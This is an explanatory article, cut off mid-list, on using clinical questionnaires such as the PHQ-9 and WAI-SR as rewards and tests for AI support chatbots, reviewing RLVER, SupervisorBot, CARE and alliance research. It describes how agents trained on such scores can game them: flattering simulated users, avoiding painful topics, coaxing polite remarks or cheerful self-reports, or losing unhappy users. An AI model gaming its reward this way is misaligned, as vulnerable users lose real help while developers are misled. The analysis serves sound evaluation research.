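# Clinical questionnaires as rewards and tests for AI support agents

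## The questionnaires and the mood signals they might replace

A support agent is a chatbot or language model that talks with people about distress, whether or not its maker sells it as therapy. Its developers must decide what counts as a good conversation so they can train and test it. They often use a mood proxy, a quick estimate of how the user feels during or right after a chat, instead of a measured health outcome.

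Doctors and therapists already give patients short questionnaires about depression, anxiety or the relationship with the therapist, and researchers have spent decades comparing the answers with diagnoses and with the course of treatment. The forms are inexpensive and familiar to clinicians, so they seem like natural replacements for the mood proxy. How well they would work depends on what each form measures and on whether its score stays valid once a model is trained to raise it.

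### How a reward trains a language model

A language model gives every possible continuation of a conversation some probability and then draws one. Send it the same sad message twice and it may reply once with a question and once with a compliment. Reinforcement learning works on that variation. The model holds a large number of conversations, and each one earns a number, the reward. A training program then adjusts the model so that replies from conversations with above-average rewards become more likely and replies from below-average ones less likely, in proportion to the gap. The basic formula, which computer scientists call the policy gradient, gives the direction of the adjustment:

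$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[(R - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_{t-1})\right]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and $J(\theta)$ is the average reward it receives with those parameters. A conversation has $T$ replies. Here $y_t$ is reply number $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is everything said before it, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_{t-1})$ is the model's probability of producing that reply after $h_{t-1}$. $R$ is the reward for the whole conversation, and $b$ is a baseline, usually the average reward of comparable conversations. The sign $\nabla_\theta$ means the change in the parameters that raises the following quantity fastest, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many conversations.

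Suppose the model answers one opening message in three ways, and the three conversations receive rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. With a baseline of 0.6, training makes the replies in the best conversation more likely with a weight of 0.3, makes those in the worst less likely with the same weight, and gives those in the middle one no weight. A clumsy reply in the best conversation also becomes more likely, because all the replies in a conversation share a single $R$. Such errors average out only over a great many conversations.

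The formula has no term for what $R$ was supposed to measure. If compliments raise $R$, they become more frequent, whether or not the person receiving them is recovering.

### Mood proxies

The simplest proxy for a user's mood is a rating at the end of a chat, where the user taps a star, a thumb or a face. A developer can also use an emotion classifier, a program that labels the user's messages as sad, angry or calm, and reward the model when the labels become more positive between the first message and the last. Both methods require conversations with users, and training takes far more of these than most researchers can collect from people in distress. Many researchers therefore have a second language model play the user and output an emotion score as the conversation proceeds.

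Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, used such a score as the whole reward. Their simulated user has a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from the support agent, the simulator reasons about how the reply would make this person feel and updates a number between 0 and 100. The conversation runs for at most ten turns and stops early if the number falls to zero. The final number, divided by 100, is $R$. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 500 such scenarios. Its average score on a benchmark of emotional-support conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of the best commercial model they tested.

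This large gain shows mainly that the agent learned to please the simulated user, because by default the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the user in both training and the benchmark. Wang and colleagues also found that praise and deep empathy became much more common in the agent's replies, with deep empathy rising about eightfold in the best-performing version, while advice stayed rare throughout. They interpret this as a move from shallow problem-solving to real empathy, and they note that the little advice the best version still gave came to raise the score, whereas it had once lowered it. The same pattern would appear if the simulated user cheered up more readily at praise than at suggestions, and the score doesn't show which explanation is right. The results also depend on how receptive the simulator is. The version of the agent that writes no reasoning before it replies scored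 61.7 on the benchmark after training with a simulator that accepted half of the agent's strategies, but only 19.8 after training with a more guarded one that accepted a third.

Wang and colleagues defend the score by citing earlier work in which it correlated strongly with the Barrett–Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire on the quality of the relationship between client and therapist. This is decent evidence that the score tracks how understood the simulated person would feel in the conversation, but not evidence about later outcomes, such as whether anyone would sleep better a month later.

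The general worry about mood proxies is that they measure how a client feels at one moment, not whether the client is recovering, and the two can move in opposite directions. A therapist who treats a phobia by exposure deliberately makes the client more frightened during the session, while a support agent that avoids every painful subject will end most chats with the client in a good mood. *When Clients Stop Following* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with simulated clients. When the client was resistant, general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 got the best marks from an automated judge, including for improved mood, largely by retreating to safe explanations and questions. Qin and colleagues attribute the better mood to the clients having faced fewer painful subjects. The finding is only suggestive, because the researchers were promoting a rival system of their own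 and every client was a language model. Their own training reward still includes the client's emotional improvement, though a separate emotion classifier checks it and a second term rewards progress through the stages of a therapy session.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRMB* that counselling goes wrong in ways that emerge only over several sessions, and that researchers have seldom checked whether the programs that score counselling replies can detect these problems.

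### What the questionnaires ask

Five instruments appear often in work on support agents. Two measure symptoms, one measures general well-being, and two measure the relationship or the session.

| Questionnaire | What it covers | Score | Usual cut-offs | Change usually taken to matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Nine symptoms of depression, past two weeks | 0–27, higher is worse | 5 mild, 10 moderate, 15 moderately severe, 20 severe | 5 points |
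| GAD-7 | Seven symptoms of anxiety, past two weeks | 0–21, higher is worse | 5 mild, 10 moderate, 15 severe | 4 points |
| Outcome Rating Scale | Well-being, past week | 0–40, higher is better | 25 for adults; lower scores resemble those of people in treatment | 5 points |
| WAI-SR | Working alliance with the therapist, no fixed period | 12 items from 1 to 5, higher is better | None agreed | None agreed |
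| Session Rating Scale | The session that has just ended | 0–40, higher is better | Below 36 the therapist should ask what was missing | None agreed |

The PHQ-9, published by Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) in *The PHQ-9*, has one item for each of the nine criteria American psychiatrists then used to diagnose major depression. Patients mark how often each problem has bothered them: not at all (0), several days (1), more than half the days (2) or nearly every day (3). The total score is the sum of the nine answers. Kroenke and colleagues chose cut-offs of 5, 10, 15 and 20 partly because they were easy for clinicians to remember; other cut-offs fitted the data about as well.

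An invented client, filling in the form twice, four weeks apart, might answer like this:

| Problem over the past two weeks | First form | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Little interest or pleasure | 2 | 1 |
| 2. Feeling down or hopeless | 2 | 1 |
| 3. Sleeping badly or too much | 3 | 1 |
| 4. Tired, little energy | 3 | 1 |
| 5. Poor appetite or overeating | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Feeling like a failure | 1 | 1 |
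| 7. Trouble concentrating | 2 | 1 |
| 8. Noticeably slow or restless | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **14** | **7** |

The first total, 14, falls in the moderate band. The same answers also meet the provisional rule for major depression in the manual for the two symptom scales, *Instructions for Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) and GAD-7 Measures*. The rule requires at least five symptoms on more than half the days, including low mood or loss of interest, though item 9, on suicidal thinking, counts if it is present at all. This client has six qualifying symptoms, but a doctor would still have to rule out bereavement, a past manic episode and physical causes. The second total is mild, and a seven-point fall counts as improvement by any of the usual standards, but the score on item 9 has not changed. The total gives a point for tiredness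 the same weight as a point for suicidal thinking. This is harmless when a clinician reads the answer sheet (the manual calls for an interview before anyone judges the risk of self-harm), but much less so when a training program uses only the total.

The questionnaires cover the past two weeks, so a form that the client completes the morning after a good conversation mostly describes the thirteen days before it. One pleasant evening cannot change an honest answer from "nearly every day" to "several days". This makes the score hard to change by cheering someone up, but also nearly useless for telling which reply helped.

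The GAD-7 works the same way. Its seven items cover nervousness, uncontrollable worry, worry about too many things, trouble relaxing, restlessness, irritability, and fear that something awful might happen. In *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues (2006) started with thirteen candidate questions and kept the seven that correlated best with the total score.

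How large a change matters is less settled than the table suggests. The 5-point and 4-point rules are common in evaluations of digital services; *Engagement Patterns and Clinical Outcomes Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, a study of an online peer-support platform, applied both. England's public talking-therapy services use thresholds of 6 points on the PHQ-9 and 4 on the GAD-7, based on a statistical estimate of how much a score can change through measurement error alone. Thresholds based on patients' own reports of improvement are smaller. In *How much change is enough?*, Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022) interviewed 400 British primary-care patients four times at two-week intervals and found that those with moderate symptoms tended to report feeling better once their score had dropped by about 1.7 points on the PHQ-9 or 1.5 on the GAD-7.

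*Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* (Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues, 2021) estimated the drop in score at which a patient has an even chance of reporting improvement. Across 1,122 patients from two depression trials, this drop averaged 3.7 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.3 on the GAD-7. It depended heavily on the starting score, ranging on the PHQ-9 from zero for people with very mild symptoms to 14 points for those with the most severe. Even with thresholds fitted to each starting score, classifications based on the PHQ-9 differed from patients' own reports in 28% of cases. A reward that gave a fixed amount per point would therefore be the same for changes that patients experience quite differently.

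The WAI-SR, the short revised Working Alliance Inventory, has four items on the bond between client and therapist, four on whether they agree about goals, and four on whether they agree about the tasks meant to achieve those goals. None of the items cover symptoms. Robert Hatcher and Arthur Gillaspy shortened it from a 36-item original and recommended a five-point answer scale, which in *Treatment provision for adults with ADHD during the COVID-19 pandemic* runs from "seldom" to "always". *The working alliance in stuttering treatment* instead used a seven-point scale, which raises the maximum score from 60 to 84. Results from the two versions are not directly comparable, according to *The Relationship Between Therapeutic Alliance, Early Symptom Change, and Outcome*, so anyone who quotes a chatbot's alliance score beside one for human therapists has to check first which scale each used.

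The American psychologists Scott Miller and Barry Duncan and their colleagues developed the Outcome Rating Scale and the Session Rating Scale in the early 2000s as a pair for use at every appointment. Each consists of four lines ten centimetres long. At the start of a session, the client marks the Outcome Rating Scale to show how the past week has gone personally, in close relationships, in work, school and friendships, and overall. At the end, the client marks the Session Rating Scale to show whether they felt heard and respected, whether the session covered what they wanted, whether the therapist's approach suited them, and how the session went overall. The therapist measures the marks with a ruler and adds up the measurements. Clients tend to rate sessions generously, so the Session Rating Scale's warning line is set high, at 36 out of 40.

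The Session Rating Scale has nearly the same form as the star rating at the end of a chat. Although it comes from clinical practice, it too covers only a single conversation. It differs in how it is used, because a low mark prompts the therapist to ask the client what went wrong. If a developer adopts the four rating lines without that follow-up, the scale is just a better-worded mood signal.

### What "validated" means

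Researchers call a questionnaire validated when they have checked it in several ways, and the checks differ in what they establish.

A reliable scale gives consistent results. One part of reliability is internal consistency, which researchers measure with Cronbach's alpha, a figure that approaches 1 as the items agree more closely. Kroenke and colleagues found alphas of 0.89 and 0.86 for the PHQ-9 in two samples of 3,000 patients each, and Spitzer and colleagues found 0.92 for the GAD-7. For the WAI-SR, *Therapeutic Alliance in Family-Based Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* reports alphas between 0.88 and 0.95, though the ADHD study found only 0.66 for the goals items. The other part of reliability is whether a person gets a similar score when they answer again soon after. Patients' PHQ-9 scores at the clinic had a correlation of 0.84 with their scores on the same questions by telephone within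 48 hours. For the GAD-7, the figure was 0.83 when patients filled it in again within a week.

A harder test for a questionnaire is whether it agrees with a diagnostic interview. In the PHQ-9 study, mental health professionals who had not seen the questionnaires interviewed 580 patients by telephone and diagnosed major depression in 41. A cut-off of 10 on the PHQ-9 identified 88% of those 41 patients (its sensitivity) and correctly excluded 88% of the others (its specificity). Even so, only 36 of the 103 patients who scored 10 or more had major depression; 34 had a milder depressive disorder, and 33 had no depressive disorder. Spitzer and colleagues tested the GAD-7 in the same way on 965 patients and found a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 82%, also with a cut-off of 10.

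An alliance questionnaire can't be checked against a diagnostic interview, because a working alliance is not a diagnosis. The evidence for the WAI-SR is that it agrees with other alliance questionnaires and has some association with treatment outcomes. In comparisons by their developers, the Outcome and Session Rating Scales correlated moderately with longer questionnaires.

Sensitivity to change, meaning whether the score moves when the patient's condition does, is the most important property for a reward or a trial outcome, but it has the least support in the original papers. A scale can distinguish ill people from well people and still respond poorly to changes during treatment. The manual describes sensitivity to change as well established for the PHQ-9. For the GAD-7, Spitzer and colleagues said in 2006 that treatment studies had yet to test it, and the later manual added only that scores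 had moved in several depression trials, where anxiety was a secondary concern.

These results depend on how the questionnaire is used and who fills it in. In *Generalized anxiety disorder 7-item (GAD-7) and 2-item (GAD-2) scales*, Aktürk, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2025) pooled the research on the GAD-7 for the medical review organisation Cochrane. At the usual cut-off, they found a sensitivity of 64%, far below the original 89%, while specificity rose to 91%. Part of the difference is due to the choice of cut-off, because a measure of accuracy that does not depend on it fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. But the populations were also very different from the first one, with many studies of people with epilepsy, cancer or heart disease. The review left out studies of people seeking help in mental health settings, who are probably more like the users of a support agent than the people it included.

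The PHQ-9 has worked somewhat better in new populations. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites a pooled sensitivity and specificity of 85% each at a score of 10. Individual studies vary widely. In the 100 studies behind *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, the best cut-off ranged from 3 to 18. Much of this variation must be chance, since half the studies had 28 or fewer cases of major depression, but some of it may be real. *The validity and reliability of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening depression* found that among primary-care patients in Botswana, a cut-off of 10 caught only 69% of cases and a cut-off of 9 did better.

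Using a questionnaire with AI support agents is a bigger change of population than using it in another country. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* gave the WAI-SR to people who were talking with software, and justified the choice with figures from psychotherapy. Those figures cannot show whether "agreeing on goals" means the same thing to someone talking with a program. When a language model fills in the form for a simulated client, the human validation does not apply at all. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models with real respondents who had the same PHQ-9 totals. For totals of 15 to 24, "not at all" made up 10% to 15% of real people's answers but under 5% of simulated patients' answers, because the models gave nearly every patient a moderate level of nearly every symptom.

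A questionnaire can be put to a new use as well as given to a new population, and validating it as a screening tool does not show that it stays accurate as a training target. Kroenke and colleagues tested whether a score of 10 picks out depressed patients in a waiting room, where nobody had any reason to push the answers up or down and no system was being trained to do so. In that setting a low score is good evidence of few symptoms, because having few symptoms is the usual cause of a low score. An agent trained to lower PHQ-9 totals might do so by treating depression, but it might also encourage users to describe a bad fortnight in cheerful terms, make them reluctant to disappoint it, or lose its unhappiest users before the second form is due. Policy-gradient training reinforces whichever of these raises the reward most reliably. There was no reason for the validation studies to test for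 such effects, and none did.

### Using a scale as a reward and using it as a test

A developer can use the PHQ-9 as a reward or as a test. As a reward, the score enters the formula as $R$ and changes what the model does. If the PHQ-9 is a test, the developer uses the score only after training has finished, so the model never learns from it.

A clinical questionnaire is much easier to use as a test than as a reward. A test needs only one or two forms per person from a few hundred people, and averaging reduces the individual errors. PHQ-9 scores at the start of one trial pooled by Bauer-Staeb and colleagues had a standard deviation of 5.8 points, so the mean of 200 people would have a standard error of about 0.4, precise enough to detect a difference between two chatbots that patients would notice. Training needs vastly more forms because it has to identify which of thousands of replies changed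 the score, but symptom forms arrive late and from few users. Training also teaches the agent to exploit weaknesses in the scale that would only make a test less accurate.

A questionnaire used as a test can easily become a reward. If a team builds ten versions of an agent, gives each to a group of users and ships the one with the lowest average PHQ-9 score, it has used the scale as a mild reward, even though no score entered a training run. The selection pressure is slight with ten versions but would be substantial with a thousand.

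A scale used as the reward can no longer serve as independent evidence that the agent works. RLVER has this problem with its simulated user, and would still have it if the PHQ-9 replaced that user. A developer who trains an agent on one questionnaire needs to test it with a different measure, preferably one whose errors have other causes, such as a severity rating by a trained interviewer who does not know which agent the person used.

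## SupervisorBot: an alliance questionnaire turned into a reward for every turn

A symptom questionnaire that covers the past two weeks can't show which reply helped. In *SupervisorBot*, Lin, Cecchi and Bouneffouf (2022) looked for a faster signal in an alliance questionnaire that nobody has to fill in. Their software processes a therapy session, estimates the quality of the working alliance at each turn, and uses that estimate as the reward for a system that suggests topics to the therapist. SupervisorBot is not a support agent, because a human still conducts the therapy. In a later demonstration paper, however, Lin and colleagues named chatbots trained on such estimates as a next step.

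### From speech to an alliance score

The software first separates the two voices in the audio and transcribes them into a list of alternating client and therapist turns. It then compares each turn with all 36 items of the full Working Alliance Inventory, of which the WAI-SR is a shortened version. Twelve items cover the bond, twelve cover tasks and twelve cover goals.

For the comparison, a program called Doc2Vec converts each turn and each item into a vector, here a list of 300 numbers. Doc2Vec learns from a large body of text to give similar vectors to passages with similar wording and context. The software measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, a quantity called cosine similarity, and adds up the results. Lin, Cecchi and Bouneffouf (2022), in *Deep Annotation of Therapeutic Working Alliance in Psychotherapy*, set out the method, which for the bond comes to this:

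$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot q_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert q_j\rVert}, \qquad B_i = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{bond}} k_j\, s_{ij}$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector for turn $i$, $q_j$ is the vector for item $j$, and $s_{ij}$ is their similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The sign $k_j$ is $+1$ for items that describe a good alliance and $-1$ for items that describe a bad one. $B_i$ is the bond score of the turn. The task and goal scores use the same formula with their own items.

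If the vectors had two numbers instead of 300, a turn might be (3, 4), the item about client and therapist understanding each other (4, 3), and the item about feeling uncomfortable with the therapist (0, 5). The turn's similarity to the first item is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, and its similarity to the second is (3×0 + 4×5) / (5×5) = 0.80. The first item counts in favour of the bond and the second against it, so together they contribute 0.96 − 0.80 = 0.16.

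A client who fills in the inventory decides whether each statement is true. Cosine similarity mostly measures whether two passages are about the same thing, so a sentence can score high against a statement it contradicts. A worked example in *COMPASS* (Lin, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2024), a later and larger study of the same method, shows the problem. An imagined client tells her therapist that she feels understood and supported and can talk without being judged. Her sentence has a similarity of 0.52 to the item "I felt uncomfortable with [therapist's name]", the highest of the three similarities the paper reports. Because the item has a negative sign, it lowers her bond score by 0.52.

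Lin and colleagues acknowledge that similarity may not distinguish a statement that contradicts an item from one that is unrelated to it. But they think the vectors already capture negation, because a version that also compared each turn with the opposite of each item performed about as well. Their own example is evidence against this, at least for that one sentence.

The sentence does end up with a high bond score, 1.41, against −0.76 for tasks and −0.66 for goals. But in each of the three examples in *COMPASS*, the three scores average zero and have a standard deviation of one, so the researchers seem to have rescaled them within each sentence. If so, the scores show that the sentence is more about the bond than about tasks or goals, but not that the bond is good. A client who complained of never feeling understood might get much the same scores.

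The scoring key is also unbalanced, with nine positively scored bond items and three negatively scored ones. If a turn becomes more similar to all twelve by 0.1, perhaps only because the client has switched from talking about her sister to talking about the therapy, its bond score rises by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A client can therefore raise the score by discussing the therapist at all, favourably or not.

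### From a score to a recommended topic

SupervisorBot recommends topics that a separate program extracted from the transcripts by finding words that tend to occur together. Lin and colleagues used seven topics: figuring things out and reminiscing; play; anger, fear and sadness; counts; ways of dealing with stress; numbers; and carrying on with something. Some of these would be odd advice from a human supervisor. For example, it is unclear how a therapist should act on a suggestion to talk about numbers.

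The system takes in ten consecutive pairs of turns and produces a point in the same 300-dimensional space as the turns. Each topic is represented in that space by the average of all the turns on it, and the system recommends the topic nearest to the point. The reward is the client's inferred alliance on one of the three scales (bond, task or goal), and Lin and colleagues trained a separate version for each.

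In the policy-gradient formula for a support agent, every reply in a conversation shared a single reward $R$. SupervisorBot has a reward for each turn, so it can in principle tell a useful suggestion from a useless one in the same session. To take later effects into account, the learning algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow a recommendation:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \approx r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

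$Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the critic's estimate of the total future reward if the system recommends $a_t$ after the stretch of dialogue $s_t$. The reward for the current turn is $r_t$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The system learns to recommend whatever the critic scores highly.

Lin and colleagues compared three algorithms of this kind. Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) is the basic version. Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3) trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate. Batch-Constrained Q-Learning (BCQ) keeps the recommendations close to what the therapists in the data did.

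Lin and colleagues used more than 950 transcripts of real sessions, recorded between 1970 and 2012 and published by Alexander Street. The transcripts yielded 219,999 choices of topic, with 95% of the data used for training and 5% kept for testing. Training only on these old recordings limits what the system can learn from the reward. When it recommends a topic that the therapist didn't raise, the transcript contains no reply from the client, so the critic has to estimate how the client would have responded.

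### What the tests measured

Lin and colleagues tested the system by correlating its recommendations with the topics the therapists had chosen. The table gives the best result for each group of patients. The session counts come from *Working Alliance Transformer for Psychotherapy Dialogue Classification* (Lin, Cecchi and Bouneffouf, 2024), which used the same collection.

| Patients | Sessions | Best correlation | Algorithm and scale rewarded |
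|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 495 | 0.38 | DDPG, task |
| Depression | 373 | 0.40 | BCQ, task |
| Schizophrenia | 71 | 0.46 | TD3, goal |
| Suicidal | 12 | 0.42 | BCQ, bond |
| All together | 951 | 0.38 | TD3, goal |

Each figure is the best of nine, one for each combination of three algorithms and three scales. The median correlation over all 45 combinations was only 0.14. The result for suicidal patients is based on very little data, because 5% of twelve sessions is less than one session, and Lin and colleagues advise treating it with caution. They also did not compare their system with a simpler one, such as one that always recommends the most common topic.

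A bigger problem is that the test favors imitation. A system that had learned to build a better alliance than the recorded therapists would sometimes have to disagree with them, and each disagreement would lower its score. A high correlation would show that the system had learned what therapists usually do next, but not that following its recommendations improves the alliance, even by the software's own measure.

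The follow-up paper, *Psychotherapy AI Companion with Reinforcement Learning Recommendations and Interpretable Policy Dynamics* (Lin, Cecchi and Bouneffouf, 2023), has weaker results. It uses the same data and reward but measures how often the recommended topic exactly matched the therapist's choice. Random guessing among the seven topics would be right about 14% of the time, and 38 of the 45 combinations of algorithm, reward scale and patient group did worse. Two combinations reached 64%, DDPG rewarded on the task scale for anxiety patients and BCQ rewarded on the goal scale for all patients together.

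Lin and colleagues call the other solutions trivial, but the two winners may be trivial too. A system that always recommends the same topic is right exactly as often as that topic occurs. Of the 45 accuracies, eleven are exactly 2.32%, four are about 31%, and two are about 64%. These three values add up to about 98%, which is consistent with each being the share of a different topic.

Lin and colleagues also examined which topics the trained systems tended to recommend. When trained with DDPG on sessions with suicidal patients, the system returned to ways of coping with stress if the reward was for bond or goals, but turned to anger, fear and sadness if it was for tasks. For depression, the task reward moved the conversation from painful feelings to play, while the goal reward kept it on the painful feelings. A therapist would thus get nearly opposite advice depending on which third of the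 questionnaire the developer had selected, and the advice about suicidal patients would be based on a dozen sessions.

The researchers call this a proof of concept, which is fair. They had no questionnaires from the clients in the transcripts, so they couldn't check whether the inferred scores matched the answers those clients would have given. They also reported no trial in which therapists followed the recommendations with real patients, and no measurement of whether any patient recovered.

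### Comparing inferred alliance with clients' own ratings

*COMPASS* applied the scoring method to the same collection of transcripts and tested it indirectly. The researchers reasoned that if the inferred scores contain something clinically real, they should help a program guess whether a session was about anxiety, depression, schizophrenia or suicidal thoughts. The best program was right 46.0% of the time with the alliance scores and 44.3% with the sentence vectors alone, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The gap is small enough to be luck, given a test of 1,000 random draws from a fifth of the sessions. In other set-ups, adding the scores or using them alone sometimes raised accuracy by as much as twelve percentage points and sometimes lowered it.

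Even a clear success would have been little evidence about alliance, because anxious and depressed people talk about different things, and any set of 36 reference sentences might pick up some of the difference. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists* lists *COMPASS* as possible material for feedback, but not as evidence that using it helps anyone manage an alliance better.

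In *CARE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to read a whole counselling session and produce the client's WAI-SR item scores with a written reason for each. They used transcripts of 793 text-based sessions with 82 clients of a Chinese online platform, who had filled in the WAI-SR after every session. Two experienced counsellors prepared the reasons for all 9,516 item scores by correcting drafts from GPT-4o. In each round of testing, the researchers used clients whose sessions were not used in training.

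| Who or what estimated the client's rating | Goal | Task | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same model trained on scores without reasons | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without special training | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o, without special training | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without special training | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| The clients' own counsellors | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

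The numbers are correlations with the clients' ratings, and they are good evidence that a transcript contains some information about how the client sees the relationship. Most of the gain comes from training on real clients' answers, which SupervisorBot lacked. The general-purpose models in the comparison date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may well do better without such training.

The counsellors' low figures are not as bad as they look, because counsellors filled in their own version of the form, which asks how they see the relationship. Nobody asked them to guess the client's answers. CARE's figures are also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose when to stop training by checking performance on the same clients they used for the reported results.

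A correlation shows only whether the model puts sessions in roughly the right order. Li and colleagues also report the mean squared error, which was 1.00 for goals, 1.05 for tasks and 0.70 for the bond, on a scale from 1 to 5. The clients' ratings had standard deviations of 1.02, 1.06 and 0.93, so always guessing the average rating would have given squared errors of about 1.04, 1.12 and 0.86. CARE's estimates for goals and tasks are barely better than that constant guess.

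The published correlations don't show whether the model can track changes in how one client feels from session to session. Each client contributed almost ten sessions on average, and some people rate nearly everything highly while others are hard to please, so a model could reach a decent correlation by recognising which sort of person is writing. To reward a support agent, it would need to detect that a client felt less understood today than last week, and preferably identify the exchange that caused it.

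The mistakes Li and colleagues found in CARE are more worrying for anyone who would train on its scores. One client arrived late and left early but wrote politely, and CARE treated the politeness as a sign of high respect. Another client began by saying that earlier counselling had helped, then gave minimal answers and stopped taking part in the session's activities. CARE gave too much weight to the opening remark. A support agent rewarded by such a score could learn to draw out polite and appreciative remarks, because that is easier than repairing the relationship with a client who is withdrawing.

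Researchers have moved from comparing vectors to asking language models for a judgement. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) had models rate therapists' empathy and other behaviour across 1,573 sessions. This approach should handle a sentence like "I don't feel understood" better than comparing vectors does, but it still needs checking against what clients report.

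### Whether a good alliance forecasts recovery

Even if the software measured the alliance perfectly, the score would be a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for a later, more important outcome. Lin and colleagues justify using it by calling the alliance highly predictive of success in therapy.

*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018), the largest summary of the evidence, supports a more modest description. It combined 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found an average correlation of 0.278 between the alliance and the outcome of treatment (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299). Squaring the correlation (0.278² = 0.077) shows that about 8% of the variation in outcomes is associated with variation in the alliance. The other 92% is associated with other factors, including how ill the patients were at the start, what happened in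 their lives, and errors in both measurements.

The link is modest but very consistent. Only 2% of the studies found a negative correlation, and the average was between 0.21 and 0.29 in every earlier summary since 1991. In 23 studies of therapy over the internet, the average was 0.275, nearly the same as face to face. The search for studies ended in April 2017, so the result doesn't cover conversations with today's language models. The studies also used 39 different alliance measures, and the best-established ones share less than half of their variance, so it is risky to assume that a new way of scoring the alliance will show the same correlation.

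An inferred score would predict the outcome even less well. If it has a correlation of 0.5 with the client's own rating, as CARE's roughly does, and its errors are unrelated to recovery, its expected correlation with the outcome is 0.5 × 0.278, or about 0.14, which explains 2% of the variation. The review of AI in therapist training cites a study that didn't use the alliance and instead predicted patients' symptoms at the next session from the language of the previous one. It explained 7% of the variation in symptoms, though symptoms at the next session are easier to predict than the result of a whole treatment.

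Researchers have argued for years about what the 0.278 means. A good alliance may help people recover, perhaps because they are more willing to do difficult things with someone they trust. But patients who start to feel better early may also come to like their therapist and agree with the plan, so the improvement would cause the high rating. In most of the studies, according to *Psychotherapy Works*, patients rated the alliance only once, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. This matters to developers because, if recovery produces the rating, training an agent to raise the rating by some other route would not help its users.

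Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The Reciprocal Relationship Between Alliance and Early Treatment Symptoms*, addressed the question with repeated measurements from one session to the next. They tested whether a patient who had a better alliance than usual at one session had milder symptoms than usual at the next, and whether milder symptoms than usual were followed by a higher alliance rating. Because this design compares each patient with themselves, people who are always agreeable or always severely ill can't create the pattern.

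According to *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden*, better alliance and lower symptoms each tended to follow the other over the first seven sessions. Flückiger described a "positive upward spiral" in a press release carried by idw, a German science news service. So the correlation probably reflects both help that comes from the alliance and improvement that had already begun. The design can't rule out something else that changes from week to week, such as a new job that improves both a patient's mood and their opinion of therapy.

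Results from treatment delivered partly or wholly by computer are less consistent. *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Depression* reviewed five studies of the link between alliance and outcome. In one, patients who rated the alliance higher after three weeks of an internet program had a larger fall in symptoms. The link remained when the researchers allowed for early improvement, which supports the idea that the alliance contributes to recovery. In another, patients' ratings at six weeks were associated with outcome in face-to-face therapy but not when therapy was combined with a program. A third study found a link in the combined treatment but not in face-to-face therapy.

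Even those who think the alliance causes recovery give little support to scoring it turn by turn. Flückiger and colleagues describe it as developing between two people over many exchanges, and they state explicitly that no particular response can be coded as the alliance. A therapist's question about a client's diary may strengthen or strain the relationship, depending on what came before and what the client does with it. Rewarding every turn solves the problem of delay, but it does so by scoring each turn on a quality of the whole treatment.

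The evidence for using alliance ratings to compare therapists is somewhat better. *Psychotherapy Works* summarises research showing that therapists who build better alliances on average also have patients who recover somewhat better. Averaging over many patients evens out much of the chance variation in who improves early, although a therapist whose methods work faster would also get higher ratings. A developer could compare two versions of a support agent in the same way, using WAI-SR ratings from users.

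## Training on questionnaires that a language model fills in for a simulated client

Real clients fill in a PHQ-9 or a WAI-SR every week or two at best, and some never complete a second one. A simulated client finishes a conversation within minutes, and a language model can then fill in the questionnaire for the client. Developers can therefore get enough scores for training without exposing people in distress to a half-trained agent. This method only works if the model's answers are close to those real clients would give.

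### Preference Tree Optimization

*Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) trained a support agent entirely on such answers. The agent practises motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people work through mixed feelings about changing a habit. The simulated clients smoke or are obese. Their profiles come from *Assessing Motivational Interviewing Sessions with AI-Generated Patient Simulations* (Yosef, Zisquit and colleagues, 2024), which combined two options each for gender, age, problem, duration and past attempts to change with three levels of cooperation to make 2⁵ × 3 = 96 clients.

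The training data come from simulated conversations, and every turn of a conversation goes through the same steps:

1. The agent writes several candidate replies to the client's last message.
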